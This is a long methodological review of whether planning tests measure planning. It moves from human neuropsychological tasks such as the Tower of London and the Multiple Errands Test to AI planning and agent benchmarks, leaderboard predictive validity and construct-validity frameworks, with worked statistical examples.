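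In *The Role of Memory in the Tower of London Task*, Phillips, Wynn and colleagues (1999) tested how doing a second task affected 36 adults' performance on the Tower of London. Second tasks that needed active control lowered performance, whether they were verbal or spatial. Repeating words improved it, so not every distraction does harm. Perhaps people do better when they picture the moves than when they talk themselves through them.

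The lower scores with the more demanding second tasks are weaker evidence about planning, because a second task that needs constant attention would probably lower scores on almost any difficult test.

In *Visuo-spatial and verbal working memory in the five-disc Tower of Hanoi task*, Gilhooly, Wynn and colleagues (2002) looked at the same question by comparing people with one another. Despite the title, the puzzle was a five-disc Tower of London. Sixty adults solved 20 problems and took tests of memory, reasoning and speed. A factor analysis produced three factors, which the researchers interpreted as spatial working memory, verbal working memory, and a mixture of age and speed. The number of moves people needed to solve the tower problems loaded only on the spatial factor.

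This result agrees with the experiment, but the study included only one planning test, so it could not have found a planning factor even if the tower measured planning well. The study shows that tower scores track spatial memory but does not establish what else they track.

The mix of abilities also seems to change with age. In *Age, working memory, and the Tower of London task*, Phillips, Gilhooly and colleagues gave younger and older adults three kinds of second task: repeating words, tapping a pattern, and producing a random sequence. Older adults relied more on verbal and spatial memory than younger adults did. Two people of different ages can therefore get the same tower score in different ways, so measurement invariance fails even between groups of people.

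### Planning before and between moves

A tower test also requires people to move the pieces, and some people are slow at that. Schumacher and colleagues proposed a pre-planning index, the share of the solution time that comes before the first move, which is supposed to cancel out differences in general speed. The table gives their retest results for healthy young adults. Agreement would be 1 if the two sessions matched perfectly.

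| Measure | First session | Second session | Agreement in the actual values | Agreement in people's relative standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time before the first move | 14.2 s | 12.3 s | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Time from the first move to the end | 8.7 s | 7.0 s | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Pre-planning index | 60.7% | 61.4% | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The index helps most when a clinic compares a patient's score with their earlier score. It is only slightly better than plain planning time for measuring differences in how much people plan, and correlations between tests depend on those differences.

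Schumacher and colleagues also compared patients with healthy people of similar age, sex and education. The 60 stroke patients spent an average of 42% of their time planning before the first move, compared with 51% for the healthy group. For 51 patients with Parkinson's syndromes, the figures were 42% and 53%. The difference was smaller for 29 people with mild cognitive impairment (42% and 47%) and was not statistically significant.

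Moving more slowly also lowers the index, so these gaps may not be due to poor planning alone. Stroke patients averaged 10.1 seconds before the first move and 14.6 seconds after it, while the healthy group averaged 12.1 and 11.8. If the patients had kept their own planning time but moved as fast as the healthy group, about half of the gap would have disappeared. The same rough calculation gives a similar result for Parkinson's disease, which slows movement. The index corrects for slowness only when it affects thinking and moving equally.

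Changing the instructions gives cleaner evidence that early planning matters. Schumacher and colleagues cite an experiment in which some people had to plan all their moves first and others had to start at once. Those who planned first were more accurate.

The time after the first move also includes thinking. Brancaccio and colleagues used a tablet that recorded when a person tapped a bead and when they tapped the peg it should go to. The time from bead to peg is mostly movement, while the time from that peg to the next bead includes deciding what to do next. On five-move problems that they solved correctly, children aged four to eight spent 35% of their time before the first move and 34% between moves. For people aged 14 and over, the shares were 52% and 21%. If both shares count as thinking time, the older group still did more than a quarter of its thinking after the first move, and the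 pre-planning index would treat that thinking as execution.

The two mathematical models in the same study use the moves themselves. Both treat a solution as a chain of steps and assume that each person knows how to solve a certain set of problems. The models differ for problems outside that set. In the pre-planning model, the person has no plan and has to guess every move. In the interim-planning model, one lucky move can turn the problem into a shorter one that the person knows how to solve.

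Suppose a guess is right 30% of the time and a known move 95% of the time. (These percentages are invented.) A person who can solve two-move problems but not a particular three-move one has these chances of solving it:

- pre-planning: 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.30, or about 3%
- interim planning: 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 27%

The study fitted both models to the moves of 1,053 people. Only the interim-planning model fitted the youngest children. Both models fitted people aged 14 to 57, though the pre-planning model fitted them better. The same was true at ages 9 to 13, but only after the researchers removed one child with a very unusual pattern of answers.

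These models show more about how people solve the puzzle than a count of correct answers does. But the researchers used them to infer planning from moves, so a child who planned three moves and forgot the last two could look like one who planned only the first. They also compared age groups instead of changing how anyone planned, and age groups differ in memory and patience too.

### Blocksworld with new names

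For language models, an obvious demand to change is familiarity. Valmeekam and colleagues created PlanBench because it is hard to tell, on everyday tasks, whether a model is planning or retrieving something it has read. The benchmark includes "Mystery" Blocksworld, which gives every action and fact a new name. Here is the six-step Blocksworld plan from earlier in both versions:

| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
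|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A |
| 2 | Put down C | Succumb C |
| 3 | Pick up B | Attack B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Overcome B from C |
| 5 | Pick up A | Attack A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Overcome A from B |

The facts change in the same way. Instead of being "on" another block, for example, a block "craves" it.

Renaming does not affect a conventional planning program, because the program uses only the facts that each action requires and changes, not the meanings of names. The renamed puzzle has the same possible arrangements, legal moves and shortest plan.

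In Valmeekam and colleagues' original tests, the best language models were poor at producing plans even with the ordinary names. Later models improved first on problems with familiar wording. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), GPT-4.1 solved 20 standard problems from a planning competition but none after the researchers replaced all the names with random strings.

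In La Malfa and colleagues' 2026 study, disguising the logistics problems made no real difference to Gemini-3-flash but cut GPT-5.4's score from 49% to 7%. GPT-5.4 could evidently read the disguised rules, because when it only had to translate them for a planning program, the two together solved every problem. Its difficulty was in finding the plan. The strange names may have made it harder to keep track of the situation, because planning means applying a rule many times, whereas translating it is mostly copying.

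The choice of new names also matters. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists 20 sets of names. One set consists of nonsense words such as "flixate" and "grample". Another nearly reverses the actions' meanings, with "release" for picking up a block and "grasp" for putting it down. Nonsense words remove the help that familiar words give, while reversed words also create interference, as in the Stroop task. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) mixes vague and deceptive names, so a lower score on its version could come from the loss of that help or from interference.

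A model that does equally well on both versions is not relying on the ordinary names, but it may still be relying on memory. The version with "attack" and "feast" has been public for years, so newer models may have trained on it. A model may also recognise the puzzle under the new names. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), the scrambled version replaces "stack" with a symbol such as "act3", but the prompt still has the comment "Blocks planning domain" above the rules, and the domain is named "mystery-blocks". A model could use these labels to translate the problem back into the familiar one.

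### The same subtask inside a longer project

Researchers can also change a task by making it part of a longer project. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tested agents on 32 everyday projects in a simulated world with 70 web applications. Later stages depend on earlier decisions, calculations and files, and a project can take thousands of steps. The best model completed 31.5% of the subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a fuller one, but no agent finished a whole project.

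Chua also gave agents some of the subtasks on their own, with the same scoring criteria. The agents did substantially better on them this way than inside the full projects. Since the subtasks and the scoring are the same, something about the surrounding project must cause the difference.

OpenHands' *EvoClaw*, a software benchmark, suggests how large such a difference can be. Leading agents often score above 80% on isolated programming tasks, but the best one scored 38% when it had to keep developing the same software. This comparison is looser than the one in HandsOffBench because the isolated tasks may not match the continuous ones.

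The difference could come from poor planning, from forgetting earlier details, or from mistakes that carry over. Carried-over mistakes alone could have a very large effect. Suppose an agent completes 80% of subtasks when it starts with correct information, and a project has ten subtasks that each depend on the one before. The agent will complete the first subtask 80% of the time, the second 64% and the tenth only 11%. The average across all ten is 36%, close to the best EvoClaw score, even though the agent's planning is no worse. Real projects are rarely a single chain, so the effect would usually be smaller.

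Even rare mistakes add up when a product has to pass every test. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) had models build 17 web products through a series of feature requests. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the tests, but at most 65% of their products worked completely. Products have 32 tests on average. If each test had an independent 2% chance of failing, only about 52% of products would pass them all, so accumulated error is more than enough to explain the result. This accumulation can also make modest progress look dramatic. Over three releases of one model family, the share of fully working products rose from 3% to 53%. By the same calculation, raising the pass rate per test from about 90% to 98% would be enough to produce that rise.

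Memory is easier to test because researchers can supply what the agent should have remembered. In *Take It From Here* (Chen, 2026), agents took over a software project and had to work out from a long history of requests which requirements still applied. They delivered a complete, correct change in 11 of 222 attempts (4.95%). When they were given the correct requirements, they succeeded in 18 of 222 (8.11%). Most of their changes left the existing software working, but only 9% passed the tests for the new request.

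Making the change was therefore the greater obstacle. Memory could still matter more than it appears to from a gain of three percentage points. An agent must both get the requirements right and make the change, so removing the memory problem cannot raise the success rate above the rate at which agents can make changes. In relative terms, supplying the requirements increased the number of successes by almost two thirds.

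In one robot experiment, much of the failure on long tasks came from losing track of what was already done, rather than from accumulated error. In *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026), a robot's control model succeeded in 85% of single actions, but when it received one instruction listing 6 to 18 actions, it completed an average of only 0.93 in a row. If failures had been independent at a rate of 15%, it would have averaged about 3.5 in a row on the shortest lists and 5.4 on the longest. The instruction gave the order of the actions, so the robot did not have to work it out. When the researchers kept the same control model and added a system that tracked progress and decided when to begin the next action, the average rose to 3.60.

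Benchmarks can be designed to make such comparisons easier. In *LADDER* (2026), another robot benchmark, each longer task contains all the subgoals of a shorter one. The shorter task might be to put a carrot on a plate, and the longer one to put both a carrot and a spoon on it. The objects do not get smaller, and the robot gets more time for each extra subgoal, so a lower score on the longer task is not due to harder grasping or a tighter deadline. It could still be due to forgetting or accumulated error.

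A further experiment with HandsOffBench could separate some of these causes by starting an agent halfway through a project, with the full history but with correct results from all the earlier stages. If the agent did as well as on isolated subtasks, inherited mistakes would explain the original gap. If it still did badly, the length of the history would be a more likely cause. Poor look-ahead would instead show up in early choices that were acceptable by themselves but made later stages harder, such as spending most of a travel budget on flights.

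### Plans that agents write but do not follow

Sun and colleagues separated planning from execution by scoring written plans without running them. That approach assumes that the agent would use the plan it wrote. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on three open-weight models. The tasks were household chores in a text-based world (ALFWorld), two sets of web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified).

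In the main condition, the agent wrote a plan and then acted one step at a time, with the plan in its prompt. A program checked whether the agent had carried out every planned step in order, allowing extra actions in between. Agents kept to their plans in 42% to 68% of attempts on WebArena and in 12% to 45% on the other three benchmarks.

Agents completed every step less often when plans were longer. Some of this is unavoidable, since a longer plan has more steps to miss. The last column of the table gives the percentage we would expect for six- or seven-step plans if agents missed steps at the same rate as in four- or five-step plans.

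| Benchmark | Model | Kept, 4–5 steps | Kept, 6–7 steps | Expected, 6–7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 39% | 31% | 26% |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6 | 32% | 18% | 19% |
| Mind2Web | Gemma 4 | 25% | 13% | 13% |
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 37% | 21% | 24% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 37% | 10% | 23% |
| ALFWorld | Gemma 4 | 50% | 5% | 36% |

A constant rate of missed steps explains the decline well on Mind2Web, but on ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 abandoned longer plans much more often than a constant rate would predict.

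The percentages are approximate, because it is hard to judge whether an agent followed a plan. When two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld attempts, their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program's judgments matched theirs about as closely as theirs matched each other's.

Having a plan in the prompt made little difference to success. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 completed 44% of tasks without a written plan and 48% with one. Success rose to 72% when Oota and colleagues used software that made the agent work in the way it had chosen, for example by revising the plan after each step or by handing subgoals to separate workers. The paper's headline figure of 92% comes from a method that tries several plans and keeps the best result, so it partly reflects extra attempts. Enforcing the model's choice did not always help. On WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 completed 47% of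 tasks with the plan in its prompt and 46% with enforcement.

The quality of a written plan also predicted success poorly. A language model rated the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3. DeepSeek-V4's plans averaged 2.84 in the condition where it succeeded 48% of the time, and 2.53 where it succeeded about 91% of the time. Within each condition, the correlation between quality and success was at most 0.18. However, most of the average ratings were above 2.4, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation.

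A high score for a written plan is therefore evidence that a model can write good plans, but not that it will act on them. Departing from a plan also isn't always bad planning. An agent that expects to find a mug in a cupboard but finds the cupboard empty should change its plan. This is planning while acting, but the program would count any planned step the agent dropped as a failure.

Researchers could test whether a written plan guides an agent by replacing it with a different plan that would work equally well. If the agent's actions changed to match the new plan, the plan was guiding them. If the agent did what it would have done anyway, scoring the plan would reveal little about how the agent chooses its actions.

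## Do planning scores predict performance outside the test?

A planning score can be useful if it predicts how well a person or an agent will do elsewhere, even if researchers disagree about what it measures. For people, tests modelled on everyday errands seem to predict performance outside the test better than tower puzzles do, but the studies are small and the comparisons are indirect. For AI models, an average of many benchmarks predicts scores on other benchmarks well, but it predicts performance on real work less reliably. There is little evidence in either case that a score predicts success because it measures planning.

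### Errands instead of puzzles

In 1991, Tim Shallice, who had devised the Tower of London test, and Paul Burgess described three patients whose head injuries had damaged their frontal lobes. All three scored well above average on intelligence tests, and two also did well on the tests clinicians use to detect frontal lobe damage. Yet all three had serious trouble organising their everyday lives.

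Shallice and Burgess gave the patients two tests that were closer to everyday life. In the Multiple Errands Test, the patient goes to a real shopping street with a list of errands, such as buying a loaf of bread, finding out a few facts and being at a certain spot at a set time. The patient must also follow rules, such as spending as little as possible and not entering a shop without buying something. The Six Elements test has three easy tasks, including arithmetic and naming pictures, with two parts each. The patient doesn't have time to finish everything but has to do some of all six parts, so someone who gets absorbed in the arithmetic will score badly however many sums they get right.

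The patients did very poorly on both tests, although each errand was easy by itself. Unlike the tower problems, the errand tests require patients to decide when to stop one task and start another. Shallice and Burgess suggested that the patients failed to return to earlier intentions when nothing around them reminded them to. If so, the errand tests depend on remembering to carry out a plan as well as on making one, so task impurity affects them too.

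Three patients can show that people with good test scores sometimes function poorly in daily life, but not how often this happens. Clinicians now have a standard battery, the Behavioural Assessment of the Dysexecutive Syndrome (BADS), which includes a modified Six Elements test and the Zoo Map test. *Prison brain?* (Meijers, Harte and colleagues, 2015) reviewed studies that compared prisoners with people who had no criminal history. The table gives the difference between the two groups, in standard deviations, on three planning measures. The last column converts each difference to a correlation between test score and group, assuming groups of equal size.

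| Test | Prisoners tested | Difference from controls | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BADS planning subtests | 30 non-violent, mostly repeat offenders | 1.00–1.66 | 0.45–0.64 |
| Porteus Maze | 20 violent | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Porteus Maze | 19 non-violent | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Tower of London | 16 violent | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Meijers and colleagues suggest that the BADS may predict people's actual functioning better than the classic tests. The figures are consistent with this, but each comes from one small study with its own prisoners and controls. With 16 prisoners and 17 controls, the true Tower of London difference could be between about −0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations, so a large difference is still possible. The correlations also depend on having as many prisoners as controls. In a population where one person in a hundred is in prison, a difference of 1.66 standard deviations would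 give a correlation of only about 0.16.

Being in prison is also a poor measure of daily functioning. Many things besides planning affect who goes to prison, and Meijers and colleagues suggest that prison life, with few choices and little activity, may itself weaken executive functions. If so, low planning scores could be a result of imprisonment rather than a predictor of it. A better study would test people first and then record how well they managed work and household tasks.

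### Frontal injury and planning scores

Clinicians have also used low executive scores to predict where a brain injury is. Basso, Bosio and colleagues (2025), in *Frontal Regions and Executive Function Testing*, tested that link in 28 patients. Sixteen had injuries towards the front of the brain, six towards the back, and six in both regions. The patients took tests that gave 25 measures of executive function. These tests included the Tower of London and the City Map, an errand-planning task. In the City Map, patients had to find a short route past ten places while respecting constraints such as shop opening hours.

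Only one difference between the groups was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Patients with injuries at the front of the brain reread the list of places in the City Map about 2.3 times as often as patients with injuries at the back. Basso and colleagues think this was probably a chance result. They conclude that the tests are not specific enough to tell the injuries apart, and that the case for executive functions being centred in the frontal lobes is weaker than many people assume.

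The study is too small to support a firm conclusion. On the Tower of London, patients with injuries at the back scored 1.4 points lower than those with injuries at the front, but the margin of error was about 5.8 points. With groups of 16 and 6, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 1.4 standard deviations or more, even before the correction. The meta-analysis that Schumacher and colleagues cite found a gap of roughly that size between patients and healthy people, and a gap between two groups of patients should be smaller.

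The sample also left out some of the people most likely to do badly. The researchers admitted only patients whose general mental functioning was normal, and excluded 11 of the original 39 for having too many missing results, in some cases because they had trouble understanding the instructions. The study had no healthy group, so it does not show whether the tests detect brain injury at all. But it does give a reason not to treat a low planning score as evidence of frontal damage in particular.

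### Predicting one AI benchmark from the others

AI researchers rarely have records of how models perform in real jobs, so they often check whether one benchmark predicts another. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) did this for four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench (work at a computer's command line), and two simulations of customer service, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. Zhu took scores for these and for eight other benchmarks of skills such as academic knowledge and scientific coding from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Ninety-six configurations of 89 distinct models had scores on all twelve, with some models appearing more than once under different reasoning settings.

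One principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance in the scores, much as in earlier studies of the general factor. Zhu then used two tests to check whether the economic benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability.

The first test was whether the economic benchmarks form a separate factor, as they should if they measure an ability of their own. To count the factors, Zhu compared the variance explained by each dimension of the scores with the amount expected from random data of the same shape. The first dimension explained as much variance as 9.53 of the twelve benchmarks, far above the 1.79 expected. The second explained only 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. By a rule Zhu had fixed in advance, there was only one factor, so the economic benchmarks failed the test. They did group together when Zhu forced the analysis to find three factors, but those factors were closely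 related.

In the second test, Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from other information. The table shows how much of the variance in the hidden scores each kind of information explained with its best-fitting prediction method.

| Information used | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 45.9% |
| Average score on the other eleven benchmarks | 77.1% |
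| Three factors drawn from the other eleven | 80.8% |
| Three factors plus other facts about the model | 80.0% |

The three factors predicted better than the average did, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. The prediction test therefore showed structure that one overall score does not capture, although the structural test had shown only one factor.

The tests give different results partly because they measure different things. Suppose two models have the same average score, but one is better at coding and the other knows more facts. Using the average, we would predict the same Terminal-Bench score for both, but using three factors, we can predict a higher score for the better coder. This improves the prediction even if the economic benchmarks have no factor of their own. The tests also differ in sensitivity. With only 96 configurations, a second dimension has to be large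 to stand out from random data, while the predictive test can detect an improvement of less than four percentage points.

The predictive result is not evidence of a separate ability to do paid work. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average. When Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the economic scores less well, the single average predicted better than the three factors. Zhu also hid only one economic benchmark at a time, so the other three could still be used to predict it, and acknowledges that hiding all four at once would be a sharper test.

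Release date also complicates the structural result. It explained about half of the variance in the main factor, and adjusting for it reduced that factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu had required a drop of at least 15 percentage points in advance and counted the 14.9-point drop as a failure. But the uncertainty range ran from a rise of about 5 points to a drop of about 33, so the true size of the effect remains very uncertain.

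### Rankings that do not carry over

A more demanding check is whether a ranking holds on problems the developers have not seen. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* that rankings by average score often fail this check. Their main evidence comes from a competition in which 149 teams entered agents for maintaining industrial equipment. The organisers ranked agents on public problems and again on hidden ones.

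In the planning track, teams' public and hidden rankings correlated at 0.69 among 20 teams. In the execution track, the correlation was −0.13 among 13 teams, with a plausible range from about −0.64 to 0.45. The planning result is a partial exception to the paper's argument, because public rank predicted hidden rank fairly well. It might have predicted hidden rank better if the public scores had been finer, since the 20 teams had only eight different scores.

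Agents can keep their rank even when their scores fall. In the planning track, average scores fell by 11.3 points on the hidden problems. This drop may not matter to a company that only wants to pick the best agent, but the public score could mislead one that needs an agent to reach a set standard.

Smaller changes to the work can also affect scores. In PHMForge, a related benchmark that Patel and colleagues discuss, agents passed 84.1% of tasks about bearings but 42.7% of tasks about motors. When the requests were as vague as a real operator's, the pass rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6%. An agent's score on one set of machines and carefully written requests may therefore poorly predict how it will do in a factory.

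Patel and colleagues propose ranking agents by predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between the agents' ranking on the benchmark and their ranking on new or altered problems. They have not yet tested the proposal, and they describe the existing evidence as too thin to confirm their position. Their definition is narrower than the usual one, because the new problems still belong to a benchmark. They have no data on outcomes such as how often operators override an agent's decisions.

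*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) examined public results for agents and found that, once uncertainty is taken into account, close ranks often do not show which agent is better even on the test itself. It is therefore unsurprising when close ranks fail to predict which agent will do better outside the test.

### Two models with similar benchmark scores

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has compared benchmark scores with performance on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for six models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. But on Epoch's own tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

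In an earlier round in October, six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, research design and building data tools, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Each model had about as much context as a new employee would, and one attempt per task without human help. The score is the share of requirements the work met. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65% is still a failure, because an editor would reject or revise every piece of work with that score.

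In October, by contrast, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65% on the work tasks, although GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead on the index. In both rounds, the index failed to predict how the two leading models would compare on Epoch's work tasks.

That is weaker evidence against the index than it may seem. The leaders are so close that small differences decide their order, and a test with 11 tasks and one attempt at each is noisy. If the gap between two models had a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks (an invented figure), the average gap over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 9 points, and a 17-point gap would be a little under two standard errors. Across a wider range of models, benchmark scores match performance on work more closely. Open-weight models, which trail the leaders on benchmarks, did poorly even on Epoch's well-defined tasks.

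Models with similar overall scores can also have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on an earlier version of the overall index, but three points behind on the part that covers software engineering. A company that wants a programming agent would learn more from the software engineering score.

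Some of the failures at Epoch look like planning failures. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Thinking through the effects of the token limit beforehand might have prevented the first mistake, but the second was an error in interpreting results. Other failures, such as Fable 5.1's cluttered chart, had little to do with planning. The average score combines all of these, so a gap between two models' scores does not show which one plans better.

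Skill at a strategy game does not establish that a model will perform well at other tasks either. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the base difficulty of Slay the Spire, a card game in which early choices shape later battles. They suggest that a model good at the game may be better able to do computer-based work, but checking this would require comparing game and work scores across many models. The game and the work tasks also share some demands besides planning, including using a computer for long stretches without help.

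### Simulated shops and a real one

Shopkeeping allows a closer comparison because Andon Labs has run both simulated shops and a real one. In 2025, it worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose products, looked for suppliers, set prices and exchanged messages with customers, while people did the physical work.

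The model lost money in the real shop, although it had made money on average in Andon Labs' original Vending-Bench simulation. Anthropic's report describes some of the reasons. The model sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let people talk it into discounts, and did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold for about $15 online. For a time it also told customers to send money to an account that did not exist.

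Most of these mistakes could have been avoided with little planning ahead. Checking the cost before quoting a price would have prevented the losses on the cubes. The discounts resulted from a failure to resist persuasion. The simulation hardly tested this, because a formula determined how many customers bought each product. In the real shop, the customers were Anthropic employees who could argue with the shopkeeper, and some enjoyed testing its limits.

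Results improved in a second phase, when Anthropic and Andon Labs used newer Claude models, gave them better tools for tracking stock and costs, and made them check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Most of the weekly losses disappeared, though employees could still talk the agents into some bad ideas. The improvement may not be due to better planning, because the models, tools and procedures all changed. The overall comparison shows that a profitable simulation does not guarantee a profitable shop, but it includes too few real shops to show how strongly the two are related.

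### Prediction and measurement are separate claims

A score can predict an outcome without measuring the ability it is named after. In Zhu's study, release timing and model scale alone explained nearly half of the variance in the economic scores. Release date predicts those scores because newer models are better at most things, not because it measures professional skill.

A planning benchmark could predict success at work in the same way. Suppose its scores correlate at 0.60 with performance at work and at 0.80 with a general capability index, and that the index correlates at 0.70 with performance at work. (These figures are invented.) Partial correlation shows how much the planning score still predicts among models with the same general capability:

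(0.60 − 0.80 × 0.70) ÷ √((1 − 0.80²) × (1 − 0.70²)) ≈ 0.09

The original correlation of 0.60 almost disappears. The benchmark would still help a company choose an agent, although the general index would help more. But the benchmark's correlation with work performance would not be evidence that it measures planning.

If the partial correlation stayed high, the benchmark would be measuring something useful beyond general capability, but that might not be planning. It might be the ability to keep track of many instructions, which matters in both written plans and office work. The errand tests may likewise predict people's daily functioning because they measure whether people remember to carry out their intentions, which even good planners can fail to do.

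Across a group of agents, scores on a good planning test could also correlate weakly with success at work, because that success depends on many abilities. An agent running a shop might forecast demand accurately and order the right stock, then lose its profit by agreeing to every discount a customer asks for.

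## Criteria for a valid test of planning in AI

A score can predict an agent's success at work without measuring planning, so developers who call a benchmark a planning test need further evidence. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers and found that many benchmark developers offer no such evidence, though most of the papers did define what they set out to measure.

The papers did worse on sampling and statistics. About 55% deliberately chose at least some items to cover the range of the task, which is a sound method, but only 17% drew any at random from a defined set. Another 12% relied entirely on easily available data. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because when two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks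 that companies publish on their own websites, such as Vending-Bench 2.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon.
2. Measure that phenomenon and nothing else.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
5. Prepare for test items to leak into training data.
6. Compare models with statistical methods.
7. Analyse the errors that models make.
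8. Justify the claim that the benchmark is valid.

They apply the list to GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark, and judge the benchmark generally valid as a test of school maths questions. They are less comfortable with treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning. People can easily make the same leap with planning benchmarks and conclude that a system plans well because it solves block puzzles.

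### Three accounts of validity

The checklist leaves open what makes a test a measure of planning. Freiesleben (2026) compares three answers in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*.

The oldest criterion comes from Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which argues that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a web of predicted relations with other constructs and with behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, scores on a test of proneness to anxiety should correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The second prediction matters as much as the first because it helps rule out that the test measures academic ambition.

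Researchers validating a planning test would write down the correlations they expect before seeing any scores. The test should correlate strongly with other planning tests, less strongly with a test of tracking objects, and, once general capability is accounted for, almost not at all with a translation test. Freiesleben suggests starting from an established theory of human abilities, in which planning tasks such as multistep search problems come under reasoning. That theory is little help with planning itself, since the standard human planning tests barely correlate with one another. If the scores contradict the expected correlations, either the test or the expectations could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first, because AI researchers have less experience validating tests than psychologists do.

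On the second account, from Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, researchers have to justify each interpretation or use of a score separately. A company that wants to use PlanBench scores to choose an agent for scheduling deliveries would need evidence that success on short, fully described problems carries over to a depot where trucks break down and customers change their orders. It would also have to consider the consequences of choosing badly. A researcher who uses the same scores to compare two training methods would need a different argument. Freiesleben objects that this account gives little guidance on what planning is.

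The third account is causal. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The concept of validity* that a test is valid if the attribute it measures exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. To meet this standard, researchers might look for the part of a language model that represents future states, disrupt it, and check that planning scores fall while other scores do not. Freiesleben doubts that researchers can currently get such evidence for complex abilities. Research on the inner workings of language models has mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition.

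Freiesleben prefers the network account because it does not require proof that a model has an inner faculty of planning. It is also easier to apply to models than to people, since a researcher can give one model hundreds of tests. But a network of correlations is weak evidence when almost all AI benchmarks correlate. Sühr and colleagues point out that this may be because they all reflect the computing power spent on training. Experiments that change one demand of a task can rule out some explanations of this kind without locating planning inside the model. A good case for a planning test would therefore combine predicted correlations with experiments.

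### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced a way to check predicted correlations. A test score depends on both the trait being measured and the method of measuring it, so scores on two planning tests may correlate only because both tests are puzzles. To separate these effects, researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table.

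Suppose a large group of models takes four tests, a puzzle and a simulation for each of two abilities, planning and arithmetic. The planning puzzle is to rearrange blocks, and the arithmetic puzzle is a set of written sums. In the planning simulation, the model runs a shop and must order stock weeks ahead. In the arithmetic simulation, it does the accounts in the same shop software. All the numbers in the next two tables are invented. Reliabilities are in brackets, and correlations between two tests of the same ability are in bold.

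| Passes | Planning puzzle | Arithmetic puzzle | Planning simulation | Arithmetic simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning puzzle | (0.85) | | | |
| Arithmetic puzzle | 0.35 | (0.90) | | |
| Planning simulation | **0.65** | 0.25 | (0.80) | |
| Arithmetic simulation | 0.22 | **0.68** | 0.38 | (0.82) |

The bold correlations are well above zero, which is evidence of convergent validity. They are also higher than the correlations between tests that share neither ability nor format (0.25 and 0.22), and higher than those between tests of different abilities in the same format (0.35 and 0.38). These two comparisons are evidence of discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske also check whether the traits relate to one another in the same pattern across methods, but that requires at least three traits.

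| Fails | Planning puzzle | Arithmetic puzzle | Planning simulation | Arithmetic simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning puzzle | (0.85) | | | |
| Arithmetic puzzle | 0.75 | (0.90) | | |
| Planning simulation | **0.40** | 0.38 | (0.80) | |
| Arithmetic simulation | 0.42 | **0.41** | 0.72 | (0.82) |

In this table, the planning puzzle correlates more strongly with the arithmetic puzzle (0.75), and even with the arithmetic simulation (0.42), than with the other planning test (0.40). The scores mostly reflect how well a model handles puzzles or simulations. A strong general factor would cause a different failure, in which all six correlations might be around 0.80. The two planning tests would then correlate more strongly than they do in the first table, but so would every other pair.

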